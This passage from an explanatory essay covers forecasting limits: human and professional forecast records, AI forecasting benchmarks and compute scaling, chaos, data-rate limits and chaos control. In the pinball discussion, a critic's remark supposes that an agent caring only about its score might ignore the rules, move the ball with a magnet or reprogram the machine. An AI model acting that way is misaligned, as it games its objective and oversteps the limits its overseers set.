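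Economic forecasts look much worse, because economists usually measure them against the trend. The Bundesbank's *The trouble with predictions* (2018) describes a study by Jörg Breitung and Malte Knüppel of professional forecasts for the euro area and the G7 countries. They compared the forecasts' squared errors with those from always predicting the average growth rate. Growth forecasts beat this baseline up to about two quarters ahead, and inflation forecasts up to about three. The study's published version, *How far can we forecast?* (2021), puts the limit at two to four quarters.

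Even the three-quarter horizon for useful inflation forecasts is partly an artefact of how inflation is measured. Inflation figures compare prices with those of a year earlier, so a forecast for next quarter already includes price changes from quarters that have passed. For the new price changes alone, the Bundesbank estimates that forecasts are useful only for the current quarter. But the samples were small, and the tests assume that the long-run average doesn't change.

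The results for technology costs and economic growth are compatible, because extending a trend can work for decades even if departures from it become unpredictable within a year.

Results from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament fit this pattern. Its 169 participants were superforecasters and specialists in subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports on the 38 questions whose answers were known by 2025. The two groups were about equally accurate, and both were much more accurate than educated members of the public. But individuals failed to beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. The participants' median answers were much more accurate than individual ones, but they didn't beat the trend rule either.

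Some of the largest errors came from change that was faster or slower than expected. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and specialists an 8.6% chance, that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and it did. Both groups also expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be far cheaper by 2024 than it was.

The institute found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on these short-term questions and their estimates of the risk of catastrophe by 2100. Short-term accuracy therefore gives little reason to prefer the optimists' long-term forecasts or the pessimists', although the institute had hoped it would show whose to trust.

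### Why old forecasts are hard to score

Muehlhauser looked for large collections of forecasts made at least ten years ahead and concluded that very little could be learned from them. Many forecasts were too vague. One from 1964 predicted that "reliable" weather forecasts would be in use between 1972 and 1988, without specifying how accurate they had to be. Others were precise but hard to check. One from 1980 predicted that 400 cities would have more than a million people in 2000, but the checkers couldn't find the population figures for that exact year.

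Forecasters also seldom gave probabilities. Someone who is right half the time has done well if they claimed to be 50% sure, but badly if they claimed to be 90% sure. Without a baseline, a high success rate may only mean that the questions were easy.

Forecasters often had little reason to be careful, since nobody planned to check their forecasts. When one method did better than another, the studies usually couldn't establish why. Muehlhauser's last reason is that past forecasts may differ too much from the ones people want to make now.

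Even careful scoring can give odd results. Muehlhauser commissioned a follow-up to the study by Fye and colleagues, and the follow-up also treated forecasts as claims about dates. One forecast, made in 1975, predicted which antennas three deep-space stations would have in 1985. It was scored as wrong by 13 years because the stations already had those antennas in 1972.

Rewarding forecasters for accuracy can itself bias their forecasts. *Time preference effects in forecasting* (2026) found strong evidence that people's preference for earlier rewards distorts their forecasts, and predicts that the distortion grows with lead time. One likely reason is that a question often closes as soon as the event happens, whereas a forecaster who correctly predicts it won't happen must wait until the deadline to be rewarded. This would push long-range estimates of risk upwards.

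### The information ceiling

When forecasts do no better than a baseline, the forecasters may have reasoned badly, or nobody may yet have the information they need. Catt (2026), in *On the Limits of Prediction*, separates these two possibilities using a score called log loss. A forecaster loses −log₂ *p* bits, where *p* is the probability they gave to what happened. That is 1 bit for a probability of 50% and 3.3 bits for 10%. For any method,

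average loss = uncertainty that remains given the available information + the method's own error.

A perfect method removes only the second term. The baseline here uses how often each outcome occurs but nothing about the present case. The average gain over this baseline can't exceed the mutual information, the average amount by which the available information reduces uncertainty about the outcome. If the mutual information is 0.01 bits at some lead time, no method can gain more than that on average, however complex it is.

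A simple example is a coin that has a 10% chance of turning over at each step. Its present face gives 0.53 bits of information about the next step, but only 0.08 bits about the fifth and 0.008 about the tenth. The best forecast is easy to work out, and more computing power couldn't improve it.

Rule 30, the rule for colouring rows of squares, is the opposite case. If the first row is random but the forecaster knows all of it, that row completely determines the colour of any square in row one million. The mutual information between the first row and that square is one full bit, the maximum for two colours. A forecaster who can't do the calculation still has to guess. More computing power would let them predict the square, though it wouldn't help them predict the coin.

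The ceiling needn't fall steadily with lead time. In Catt's example of monthly data with a strong yearly cycle, past values help predict the next four months and months 11 to 13, but not the months in between. The ceiling also depends on what the forecaster knows. In the same example, adding a new indicator makes months six to eight predictable, which a better model of the old data could not have done.

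Better forecasts can be valuable even when the ceiling in bits is low. For a disaster that happens once in 10,000 cases, perfect foresight would gain only about 0.0015 bits per forecast on average, because the baseline is nearly always right, but people in the disaster's path would still want the warning.

### What the human record can reveal

A forecaster's errors can come from missing information or from poor use of the information available, so a low score is harder to interpret than a high one. If the nuclear specialists weren't lucky, then something knowable in 1988 and 1997 indicated which countries would test weapons by 2022, and the best achievable score was at least as high as theirs.

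People's forecasting failures sometimes show that they could have done better with the information available. Individuals in the 2022 tournament lost to a rule that used only past trends, which they could have looked up. This doesn't mean they lacked computation, because they may have been hasty, biased or attached to a wrong theory, and more calculation doesn't necessarily fix those problems.

Human track records can't show how far ahead it is possible to forecast. For economic growth, the limit of about two quarters may be close to the maximum, since other methods often fail to improve on the professional consensus. But economists largely share the same data and ideas, so they may all be missing the same thing. Catt's mutual information can be estimated directly from a long series of similar observations, but there are too few wars or secessions for that. A better test is to give a more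 capable forecaster the same information and see whether its forecasts are more accurate. This is one reason to compare people with AI systems on identical questions.

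## Do AI forecasters see further when given more computing power?

AI systems and the best human forecasters now answer the same questions using much the same news. The AI systems have roughly caught up on questions that resolve within a few months, partly because of extra computation. Researchers know much less about longer lead times, because few AI forecasts for more than a year ahead have reached their resolution dates.

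### How an AI system makes a forecast

A language model's training data stop at some date, so a forecasting system has to supply it with recent news. Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs dozens of simple bots for comparison. Each one searches for news about a question, gives the model a summary and asks for a probability. Metaculus tells the model to first note how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, and how the answer could turn out to be no or yes. A bot generally does this five times and combines the answers, according to Metaculus's *FutureEval spring results* (2026).

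Stronger systems do more at each stage. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026) describes one from Cassi AI. It splits a question into sub-questions, writes search queries, and filters the results for relevance and date. For example, a question about whether a government will fall by June might lead to searches about its majority and the next budget vote. Several models then make forecasts, and another model analyses their reasoning to produce the final forecast.

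Inference compute is the computation a trained model uses to answer a question. Forecasting agents use most of it to find, read and reason about evidence, and the probability they give at the end is only a few tokens (words or parts of words) long. *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents* (2026) reports that a typical agent looks at 50 to 300 search snippets, reads 5 to 20 pages in full and processes 80,000 to 200,000 tokens. This takes five or six minutes and costs $0.15 to $0.50.

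Unlike a weather model, an event forecaster doesn't have to compute every step between now and the forecast date, so it can answer a question about 2036 with about as much computation as a question about next month. The longer-range forecast will usually be less accurate, and the important question is how much extra computation would make it as accurate as the shorter one.

A language model does need more computation to forecast further ahead when it predicts a whole series, such as electricity demand for every hour of the next month. In *Efficient Test-Time Scaling for LLM-based Time Series Forecasting*, Le, Tran and colleagues (2026) point out that each time a model revises such a forecast, it must process the long series again. Its small corrections can also add up until they distort the overall trend. Their system uses a small model to predict the rough shape and then a language model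 to add detail, and it takes about a seventh of the time of the usual approach.

### How AI systems compare with the best people

Metaculus compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. If the answer to a question turns out to be yes, the bots' score is 100 × ln(*b*/*p*), where *b* and *p* are the probabilities of yes given by the bots and the professionals. The table shows the average scores from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026). The last column converts them as if every question had a yes-or-no answer.

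| Season | Bots' score | Probability bots gave to what happened, compared with professionals |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | 11% lower |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | 9% lower |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | 16% lower |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | 18% lower |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 1.2% lower |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 0.3% lower |

Neither of the 2026 gaps is statistically significant, but the best individual forecasters are still people. In summer 2026, four of the ten professionals beat every bot, down from nine in spring.

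People and bots also compete in the Metaculus Cup. AI systems took the top two places in September 2026, AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, after the best AI came third in the spring Cup. Luck affects these results a good deal because a Cup has only about fifty questions, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026).

The other main comparison is ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs. Half of its questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites. A computer generates the rest from regularly updated data, for example by asking whether protests in Niger will increase by at least 10%. In *ForecastBench*, Karger, Chen and colleagues (2024) gave 200 questions to 39 superforecasters, 500 members of the public and a range of AI models. The superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.096, compared with 0.121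 for the public and 0.122 for the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

By July 2026, systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. If Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one, in the same direction, about 41% of the time. The equivalent figure for xAI's and Google DeepMind's systems was about 15%. These results are consistent with equal accuracy but don't prove it.

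The Forecasting Research Institute warns that it last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so its comparison depends on a statistical extrapolation that becomes less reliable with time. This is the main objection in *Not So Fast* (2026), a reply from Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' services. Good Judgment also objects that many of the market questions are really ones to answer from a database, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for fall 2026, but no results had appeared by early December.

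Good Judgment also suspects that some systems copy market prices, which ForecastBench provides with the questions. One model's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with those prices. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) compared 527 entries with the market price on the day forecasts were due. Of these, 442 did significantly worse than the price, and none did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests. The comparison is slightly harsh on the entries, since forecasters saw prices from ten days earlier.

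Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest to beating the market. The superforecasters had also seen the market prices, and at least one wrote that the current price looked about right. Both may therefore owe much of their accuracy on these questions to other people's research. The Metaculus comparison is better evidence that AI has caught up, because Metaculus hid the professionals' forecasts from the bots and both teams answered the same questions at nearly the same time.

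### What more computation has improved

Models trained with more computation have made better forecasts. In the 2024 results, each tenfold increase in estimated training computation was associated with a Brier score about 0.028 lower, slightly more than the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the superforecasters. Karger and colleagues projected that models would match superforecasters at about 6.5 × 10^26 operations, but the upper end of the 95% confidence interval was almost a thousand times the lower end.

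This trend can't continue unchanged. Starting from the superforecasters' score, four more tenfold increases in computing power would take the line below zero, the score for perfect foresight. As with weather forecasts, better data and methods may also explain part of the trend.

The evidence on inference compute is cleaner, because researchers can run the same model with different amounts of reasoning. Metaculus tested eight pairs of bots that differed only in how much the model reasoned, and the bot that reasoned more scored higher in every pair. If reasoning made no difference and the pairs were independent, this would happen by chance once in 256 tries, but the pairs weren't fully independent because they all answered the same questions. The bot using GPT-5.1 scored 11.3 with high reasoning and 4.6 without it. On yes-or-no questions, that difference is equivalent to giving the actual outcome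 about 7% more probability.

Systems that search and check more have also overtaken the simple bots. Metaculus's best simple bot came 2nd of 96 in spring 2025, 14th of 134 that fall and 18th of 173 in spring 2026. The leading systems pulled ahead partly because they used newer models. Nine of the top ten bot makers who answered a survey in spring 2026 used GPT-5.4, while the best simple bot used GPT-5.1.

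### Where extra computation stops helping

*FutureSim* (Goel, Chandak and colleagues, 2026) replayed three months of news to AI agents, one day at a time, starting from 24 December 2025. The agents could search about seven million older articles and about 244,000 new ones added during the replay. They forecast 330 events and could revise their forecasts at any time. The questions were open-ended, such as who would become Nepal's next prime minister, so the agents had to think of the possible answers themselves.

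The best agent, GPT 5.5, ended with the right answer as its top choice 24.8% of the time. That looks low partly because Goel and colleagues had removed questions that models could already answer from old news. The agent's forecasts improved as they raised its reasoning effort to "high", but the highest setting, "xhigh", didn't improve them further. Without reasoning, its probabilities got worse by more than its choice of answers did, which suggests that reasoning helps a good deal with judging how confident to be.

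At the highest setting, one run used 12.4 million tokens, about 38,000 per question, over about 3,700 turns. Goel and colleagues used a subscription costing about $220 a month and estimated that paying by the token might cost around ten times as much. A run with a different model, Qwen3.6 Plus, cost about $150 but gave the worst forecasts, while DeepSeek V4 Pro did better for about $50.

More reasoning doesn't always improve research either. FutureSearch, a company that builds forecasting agents, tested models on 169 web research tasks, which involve finding and checking facts but not forecasting. The table shows three models' scores at different levels of reasoning effort, with the cost per task in brackets.

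| Model | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 0.514 ($0.24) | 0.532 ($0.36) | 0.553 ($0.53) |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.487 ($0.23) | 0.496 ($0.31) | 0.540 ($0.36) |
| GPT-5 | 0.496 ($0.25) | 0.486 ($0.35) | 0.481 ($0.39) |

Opus 4.6 scored 8% higher for a little over twice the money, and GPT-5 got slightly worse as it spent more.

Another way to use more computation is to make many forecasts and average them. Suppose each forecast has an error with variance σ² and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ. The average of *N* forecasts then has an error variance of

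σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/*N*).

If ρ, the correlation between the forecasts' errors, is 0.5, averaging five forecasts removes 40% of the variance, but averaging a million removes only 50%. The remaining variance comes from mistakes that all the forecasts share, such as relying on the same misleading article.

The formula assumes that the forecasts are equally good. When they aren't, a larger team can do worse. In summer 2026, the team of the ten best bots scored −0.26 against the professionals, while a team of all 274 scored −12.08. In spring, teams of two to ten bots had performed about equally well, but performance declined as teams grew beyond ten.

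Combining good forecasts helps a little. On 2,386 questions asked in spring 2026, FutureSearch's combination of several agents' forecasts had an error score (which works like a Brier score) of 0.116, compared with 0.120 for the best single agent, which used Claude Opus 5. The difference was statistically significant.

In their most informative test, Goel and colleagues withheld all articles after 24 December. GPT 5.5 then got only 17.9% of the answers right, even at the highest reasoning setting. It kept revising its forecasts through the three simulated months, but the revisions mostly made it more confident. By the end, its probabilities scored worse than if it had made no forecasts. This fits Catt's argument that no method can get more out of the available information than it contains, although the agent probably fell well short of that limit.

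### From better accuracy to longer lead times

All of these comparisons measure how computation affects accuracy at lead times of days to months. To work out how much further ahead a system could look with the same accuracy, we also need to know how quickly accuracy falls as lead time grows.

Suppose that more computation lowers a system's Brier score by 0.005. If scores normally worsen by 0.01 with each extra month of lead time, the system can forecast about two weeks further ahead with the same accuracy. If they worsen by 0.01 with each extra year, it can forecast six months further ahead. A small gain in accuracy can therefore extend lead time a lot for slow-changing subjects, but hardly at all for fast-changing ones.

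In weather forecasting, Thompson and colleagues could make this conversion because NOAA had recorded errors at each lead time for decades. ForecastBench could eventually make the same conversion possible for events. Its data questions require a separate forecast at each of eight lead times, from 7 days to 10 years. But its headline 2024 comparison with superforecasters pooled the forecasts for 7, 30, 90 and 180 days into one score, which hides any difference in accuracy between lead times.

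FutureSim offers a rougher measure. The agent with no new articles forecast about seven weeks ahead on average, judging by the months in which the questions resolved. When Goel and colleagues asked GPT 5.5 each question separately one day before the answer became known, with up-to-date news, it got 31.2% right instead of 17.9%. Being closer to the event helped a great deal, but the agent still missed most of the answers.

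Newer information accounted for only part of the improvement. The agent that followed the news day by day could read the same articles before each answer became known, yet it got only 24.8% right. Goel and colleagues found that agents tend to stick to their earlier forecasts. In another test, the researchers gave every agent the same weak forecasts to start from, and after three months of news, none had improved enough to score better than making no forecasts.

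In another test, GPT 5.5 got the results of just one search, made the day before each answer, and its accuracy halved to roughly 16%. Extensive searching through news about seven weeks old therefore led to the right answer slightly more often than a single search of the latest news, so in this case extra computation made up for forecasting several weeks further ahead.

That result is tentative because it comes from one model and one set of questions. It also counts only the agent's top answer, not the probabilities it assigned. In both tests the agent was so overconfident that its probabilities scored below zero, which means anyone relying on them would have done better with no forecast.

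FutureSearch found a hint that a stronger model's advantage lasts over longer lead times. Claude Opus 5's lead over other models was smaller on questions that resolved within days of late May 2026 than on questions that resolved six weeks later. FutureSearch was checking whether the model had learned the answers in training, which would have made its lead largest on the earliest events. The result is indirect evidence about lead time, and six weeks is a short range.

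### Beyond one year

AI forecasters have almost no record to compare with the 25-year record of human forecasts about nuclear weapons and borders. ForecastBench collected its first forecasts in July 2024, and of its fixed lead times, only those of one year or less have come due. The three-year forecasts from that round come due in July 2027 and the ten-year ones in July 2034. For systems that entered in mid-2026, the one-year forecasts won't come due until mid-2027.

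Researchers can avoid some of the wait by testing models on past events, as FutureSim does, but they have to keep the outcomes hidden from the models. Goel and colleagues found that limiting a commercial search engine to earlier dates wasn't enough. In one simulation set on 30 January 2026, an agent searched for favourites in the women's Olympic downhill. It found a page dated 9 January that listed the medallists from the race on 8 February, because someone had updated the page but its date hadn't changed.

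A frozen archive of old articles solves that problem, but the model may have learned the outcomes in training. Claude Opus 5's training data run to May 2026, so by December a fair test could cover forecasts only about seven months ahead. Models with training data that stop in 2023 could be tested on events three years later, but the results would mostly show what AI could do in 2023.

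## Can an agent avoid the cost by predicting less or by acting on what happens?

An agent can avoid much of the work of a long forecast by predicting only coarse quantities and by observing the world often enough to correct its course. For example, a sailor starting a three-week crossing can't forecast the gusts of the final day, but can choose a route from the season's usual winds and trim the sails as each gust arrives.

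### Why averages outlast the weather

In January, forecasters in Europe can't predict the temperature on 14 July, but they know that July will be warmer. The tilt of the Earth's axis determines how much sunlight each season brings, and errors in today's wind measurements don't affect it. The ocean has a similar influence over months. Warming its top two and a half metres by one degree takes about as much heat as warming all the air above by the same amount, so a large warm patch of sea persists through many weeks of changing weather.

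Averaging makes such slow influences easier to detect. Suppose that daily temperatures vary around normal with a standard deviation of 4°C, and that each day's departure has a correlation of 0.7 with the previous day's. The weather then gives the 90-day mean a standard deviation of only about 1°C. If a warm ocean adds 1°C to the whole season, the chance that any one day is warmer than normal rises from 50% to 60%, but the chance that the season is rises from 50% to 84%.

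Even coarse quantities can be predicted only so far ahead. An El Niño helps forecasters only until it fades, and the average temperature of the 2080s depends on how much carbon dioxide people emit before then. Heninger and Johnson also warn that the statistics of some chaotic systems are unpredictable. A system may have several long-run patterns of behaviour, with tiny details of its starting state determining which one it settles into, or the pattern may change chaotically over time.

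### What chaos leaves behind

The AI safety researcher John Wentworth has argued that the physical world usually works this way, with chaos erasing most information about a system and leaving a few summaries that still matter later. His example is an idealized, frictionless billiards table. As in pinball, each collision multiplies any error in aim, so a forecaster soon can't predict where the balls will be. But collisions don't change the total energy, so a forecaster who knows it to within 1% at the start will know it just as precisely after a thousand collisions.

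The missing information still exists, because someone could in principle run the collisions backwards, but it is now spread across combinations of digits too fine to measure. Wentworth compares this to learning that two hidden coins landed the same way up, but not which way.

No one could track every molecule in a box of gas, but its energy, volume and number of molecules are enough to predict its pressure. Wentworth extends the argument from distant times to distant places. A listener across a room can hear the sound waves of a speaker's voice, but can't detect any effect from the motions of individual molecules in the speaker's throat. If this is right, an agent loses very little by ignoring such details, because it couldn't have used them.

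The argument doesn't establish how many useful summaries there are. Wentworth says this is an empirical question, and a system with a billion variables might need three summaries or nearly a billion. Readers pointed out that living things preserve details that chaos would otherwise erase. For example, cells copy genes almost exactly for thousands of generations, and people lock valuable objects away. The review *A rough and incomplete review of some of John Wentworth's research* describes his intuitions as good but the technical ideas he has built on them as unimpressive.

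### When a decision needs the missing detail

A summary that remains predictable may also be useless for the decision at hand. For example, knowing the total energy of the balls doesn't help a player pot the black ball.

A forecast has practical value only if it could change what someone does. Suppose a market stallholder can pay to cover $1,000 of goods that rain would ruin, and it rains one day in ten. If covering them costs $10, a stallholder without a forecast should do it every day. A perfect daily forecast would cut the average cost from $10 a day to $1, because the stallholder would pay only on wet days. If covering them costs $500, a stallholder without a forecast should never do it, and will lose an average of $100 a day. A perfect forecast would cut that to $50. Relying on the long-run average instead of a perfect forecast therefore costs $9 a day in the first case and $50 in the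 second.

Insurers can often rely on averages because they cover many separate risks. If each of 10,000 houses has a 1% chance of burning down in a year, an insurer can expect about 100 fires, give or take 10, without knowing which houses will burn. This estimate fails if one wildfire can destroy them all. The trader might also manage without a forecast by watching the sky and covering the stock when clouds appear.

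### A steady supply of modest measurements

Suppose an agent tracks an unstable system through a sensor that can send only a limited number of bits per second. The agent's uncertainty about the system's state grows exponentially at a rate given by the Lyapunov exponent λ, and each bit can at best halve it. To keep the uncertainty from growing, the agent needs at least λ/ln 2 bits per unit of time. If errors grow in several independent directions, it needs at least the sum of the rates for those directions.

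This is the data-rate theorem, which Kawan (2020), in *Control of chaos with minimal information transfer*, calls a classical result for linear systems. It gives the lowest data rate at which a controller can stabilize such a system. One use is coordinating unmanned underwater vehicles, because water limits how fast they can send data.

For the Lorenz model, whose only positive exponent is about 0.906, the formula gives 1.3 bits per unit of time, or about 13,000 bits over 10,000 units. To predict all 10,000 units from the start, a forecaster would need the same number of bits in a single measurement, accurate to about 3,900 digits. An agent that measures once per unit of time can use an ordinary instrument, because errors grow about 2.5-fold on average between measurements. An instrument accurate to 1% typically keeps the agent's estimate within about 2.5%.

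The difference in energy is even larger. If the variables were positions in metres and an error of one metre were acceptable, the rough photon formula implies that the single measurement would need a photon of about 10^3,910 joules. Measuring once per unit of time would take ten thousand photons with a total energy of about 5 × 10^-21 joules. However, the agent that measures repeatedly only ever knows the present and the near future, so it learns about time 10,000 only shortly beforehand.

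The figure of 1.3 bits is an average, and guaranteed tracking can take much more. Kawan, Matveev and Pogromsky (2020) distinguish three guarantees in *Remote state estimation problem*. The weakest is that the error stays within any chosen limit if the initial estimate is good enough. The minimum data rate for this is the system's topological entropy, which measures how quickly the number of distinguishable paths grows. A stricter guarantee is that the error never exceeds a fixed multiple of its initial size, and the strictest is that it also shrinks exponentially to zero. Both of these have the same minimum rate, which is usually higher than the topological entropy.

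*Numerical approximation of the data-rate limit for state estimation under communication constraints* (Hafstein and Kawan, 2018) gives an earlier upper bound for the Lorenz model of 17.06 bits per unit of time to keep the error within a fixed multiple of its initial size. This equals the rate at which errors grow near the point where all three variables are zero, which is 13 times the average rate, so a channel with enough capacity for that region has capacity to spare almost everywhere else. If a system has random noise, no finite rate is enough to track it to arbitrary accuracy, though an agent that tolerates some error can still track it at a finite rate.

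Controlling a system may take less information than tracking it, because the controller may not need to know exactly where the system is. Kawan studied how much information a controller needs to keep certain chaotic systems inside a region. The lower bound is the total instability minus the part that never pushes the system out. Keeping the Lorenz model within its usual range takes no information, since the model stays there by itself. Holding a chaotic system to a single repeating path, however, takes a steady supply of information.

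### Steering chaos with small pushes

Around 1950 John von Neumann expected that people would learn to control unstable processes. The physicist Freeman Dyson disagreed in lectures in 1985, arguing that a small push to a chaotic system leads only to other chaotic motions. According to *The Control of Dynamical Systems* (Dubé and Després, 1999), Dyson's view was conventional until 1990, when a new method showed that von Neumann had been right.

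That method came from Ott, Grebogi and Yorke (1990), in *Controlling Chaos*. A chaotic system typically passes close to infinitely many repeating cycles, but it never stays on one because they are all unstable, like a ball resting on a saddle. The method keeps the system on a chosen cycle:

1. Record the system for a while and look for moments when it nearly repeats itself, which reveal the cycles. Choose the most useful one.
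2. Measure how quickly the system leaves that cycle, and how the cycle shifts when some adjustable setting changes slightly.
3. Wait until the system wanders close to the cycle by itself.
4. On each pass, adjust the setting just enough to make the system land on a path that leads back to the cycle.

The logistic map with its constant changed from 4 to 3.9 is a simple example. The map is still chaotic, but if *x* is exactly 0.74359, it stays there. Suppose *x* is 0.001 above that value. Without a correction, *x* will be 0.0019 away after the next step, and the gap will keep growing. Raising the constant to 3.91 for one step brings *x* within about 0.000002 of the target. Later corrections can be much smaller.

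The controller predicts only one pass ahead and doesn't need the system's equations. But it may have to wait a long time before it can start, and halving the largest push it can make more than doubles the average wait. Noise can also knock the system off the cycle, and then the controller has to wait for it to return.

Within months of the paper, another team tried the method on a magnetoelastic ribbon, a thin metal strip whose stiffness changes with the magnetic field around it. The team had no equations for the ribbon's chaotic swaying, but by making small changes to a single setting, they made it repeat the same movement every cycle or every second cycle, and switched between the two at will. *Control Principles of Complex Networks* (2015) lists further successes with a laser, a diode circuit, a loop of circulating fluid and an oscillating chemical reaction.

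Controllers can also use chaos to save time. *Using the sensitive dependence of chaos (the "butterfly effect") to direct trajectories* (Shinbrot, Ditto and colleagues, 1992) showed experimentally that small pushes could quickly steer a chaotic system from any starting state to a chosen state it could reach, because the effect of a push grows exponentially, as an error does. In a magazine article also called *Controlling Chaos*, Ott and Spano (1995) call it a paradox that the same sensitivity prevents long-range prediction and allows control by tiny pushes.

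This is less of a paradox when we compare the size of the push with that of the agent's measurement error. If the error is larger, it hides the effect of the push, because both grow at the same rate. Using a tiny push to produce a chosen distant result therefore takes as much precision as forecasting that result. In the experiments, repeated corrections to the motion remove the need for this precision.

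### The argument over pinball

Heninger used the pinball calculation, which shows that prediction fails after about 12 bounces, to argue that chaos limits the skill of any player, however intelligent. He reasoned that players who can't predict what will happen can't plan a strategy that works consistently.

In an online discussion of the calculation, one critic replied that the number of predictable bounces has almost nothing to do with a player's score. Heninger had already noted that professionals avoid the chaotic parts of the board. They catch the ball with a flipper, hold it, and aim for a ramp that scores points and returns the ball to the flippers, so they don't need to make hard predictions. According to the critic, professionals can play this way for days without losing a ball, and stop only because they get tired.

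The length of such a game depends on how reliable each step is, as with other long tasks. The player never has to predict more than a few seconds ahead.

The critic also argued that fast reactions, good predictions and powerful means of action can partly replace one another. The plasma in a fusion reactor is turbulent and would escape within milliseconds, but a fairly simple controller that reacts quickly enough can hold it. An agent that cared only about the score might also ignore the rules and move the ball with a magnet or reprogram the machine.

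Other participants were less convinced, and one maintained that no agent can control more than it can predict. Each correction does depend on a prediction, since the flipper has to be in the right place when the ball arrives, but the agent only has to predict as far as its next chance to act. Heninger's limit holds for the table he analysed, where a ball bounces among three disks and nobody can touch it after the launch, but it doesn't limit scores in real pinball, where players can redirect the ball with flippers.

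### Where correction fails

An agent that gets its information late has to act on an old state of the system. Claussen and Schuster (2004), in *Improved control of delayed measured systems*, show that with a delay of τ steps, the basic method of Ott and colleagues works only if deviations grow by a factor of less than 1 + 1/τ per step.

A controller can overcome this limit by remembering its recent pushes and calculating where the system must be now. But errors grow during the delay, so the system has to come much closer to the cycle before control can begin. The table shows both effects. The last column compares the wait with what it would be without a delay, assuming that deviations double at every step.

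| Delay | Growth per step must stay below (basic method) | Wait before control begins (with prediction) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 2.0 | About the same |
| 2 steps | 1.5 | About 2 times as long |
| 5 steps | 1.2 | About 16 times as long |
| 10 steps | 1.1 | About 500 times as long |

Frequent observation makes long forecasts unnecessary only if the agent can also respond quickly. If its response is delayed, it still has to forecast across the delay, and the resources this requires grow exponentially with the delay's length.

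When deviations grow over time, an agent with limited power to act can't correct large ones, however much information it has. Suppose a deviation grows by a factor of *g* at each step and the agent can then push the system back by at most *U*. The agent can shrink the deviation only if it is smaller than *U*/(*g* − 1). If deviations double at each step and the largest push is one centimetre, the agent can't recover from a deviation of more than one centimetre. If they grow by 10% at each step, it can recover from almost ten centimetres.

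Some choices cannot be corrected later. A city can raise its sea wall by half a metre whenever tide gauges show that it needs to, but if it builds an airport on low ground, it has to predict the sea level correctly over the airport's lifetime. Agents can often keep their options open, for example by giving the first wall foundations wide enough for a taller one, but they have to commit extra resources before they know whether they will need the option.

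Other agents make both prediction and correction harder because they respond. Suppose the percentage of drivers who use a bridge is 80 minus 0.6 times the published forecast. If the forecast is 80%, only 32% will use the bridge. A forecast of 50% would come true, but to find it the forecaster has to know how drivers respond to forecasts as well as where they want to go.

Opponents may also try to be unpredictable. In rock-paper-scissors, someone who chooses at random can't be beaten by prediction more than a third of the time, however intelligent the other player is. But randomness protects a player only until the choice becomes visible. A robot hand from a University of Tokyo laboratory reacts instead of predicting. It uses a high-speed camera to detect which shape the human hand is starting to form, then makes the winning shape a few milliseconds later.

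Fast reactions can also help the agent's opponents. An agent may plan a small change that would grow into a large effect over a week. If someone much less intelligent than the agent notices the change and reverses it within a minute, the plan still fails.

### Predicting one's own limit

An agent may want to know how far ahead it can trust its own forecasts. In *Dual Computational Horizons*, Ganguly (2025) defines an agent's prediction horizon as the longest time for which its forecasts stay within a given tolerance from every starting state. Ganguly claims that a consistent reasoning system can't compute its own horizon for arbitrary chaotic environments.

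The proof is a sketch with serious gaps. It relies mainly on the halting problem. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can determine whether a given computer program will ever stop. To use this result, Ganguly would have to show how to turn any program into an environment whose prediction horizon reveals whether the program stops. Ganguly asserts that the two problems are related but doesn't construct such an environment.

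One of the paper's own assumptions also weakens its argument. Ganguly assumes that forecast errors grow at least exponentially, so every forecast must fail by a certain time. An agent that knows the true rules can compare its ordinary forecasts with more precise ones, step by step, until they differ by more than the tolerance, and this search is certain to end. Liao and Wang's high-precision runs allow this check for the Lorenz model, where ordinary arithmetic is reliable to about time 35. Checking every starting state would take far more work, but it is possible in principle for a known rule in a bounded region, except where the error exactly equals the tolerance. An agent that doesn't know the true rules can't do this, but the obstacle is missing information rather than computability.

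Ganguly also appeals to Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, that a consistent system of arithmetic can't prove its own consistency. The theorem doesn't imply that a statement about a particular forecast is unprovable. Contrary to what the paper suggests, it also doesn't imply that an agent's model of itself must be incomplete, since a computer program can contain a full copy of its own code.

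A weaker version of the claim is easy to prove. An environment could run a computer program and contain a lamp that stays off unless the program stops, after which it flickers chaotically. An agent that always predicts "off" will eventually be wrong if the program stops, and will otherwise always be right. An agent that could compute its own horizon in every such environment could therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible. However, this example doesn't satisfy Ganguly's assumption about exponential errors, and few practical forecasts depend on anything like the lamp.

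A more common difficulty is that an agent's future may depend on decisions it hasn't made yet. It can't always predict those decisions faster than it can make them, because it could look at the prediction and do the opposite. But often it doesn't need to predict them. Someone with a thermostat can be confident that the living room will be at 20°C next Tuesday without knowing when the heating will switch on, because the thermostat will adjust the heating to the weather. The forecast will be wrong if the boiler breaks or the night is colder than it can handle.

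## How much advantage over people would a smarter agent still gain?

How far ahead an agent can see doesn't settle how well it would do against people, since people can't predict much of the world either. Several writers have nevertheless argued that a far smarter agent would have only a small advantage because it would see only slightly further.

### How close people are to the limit

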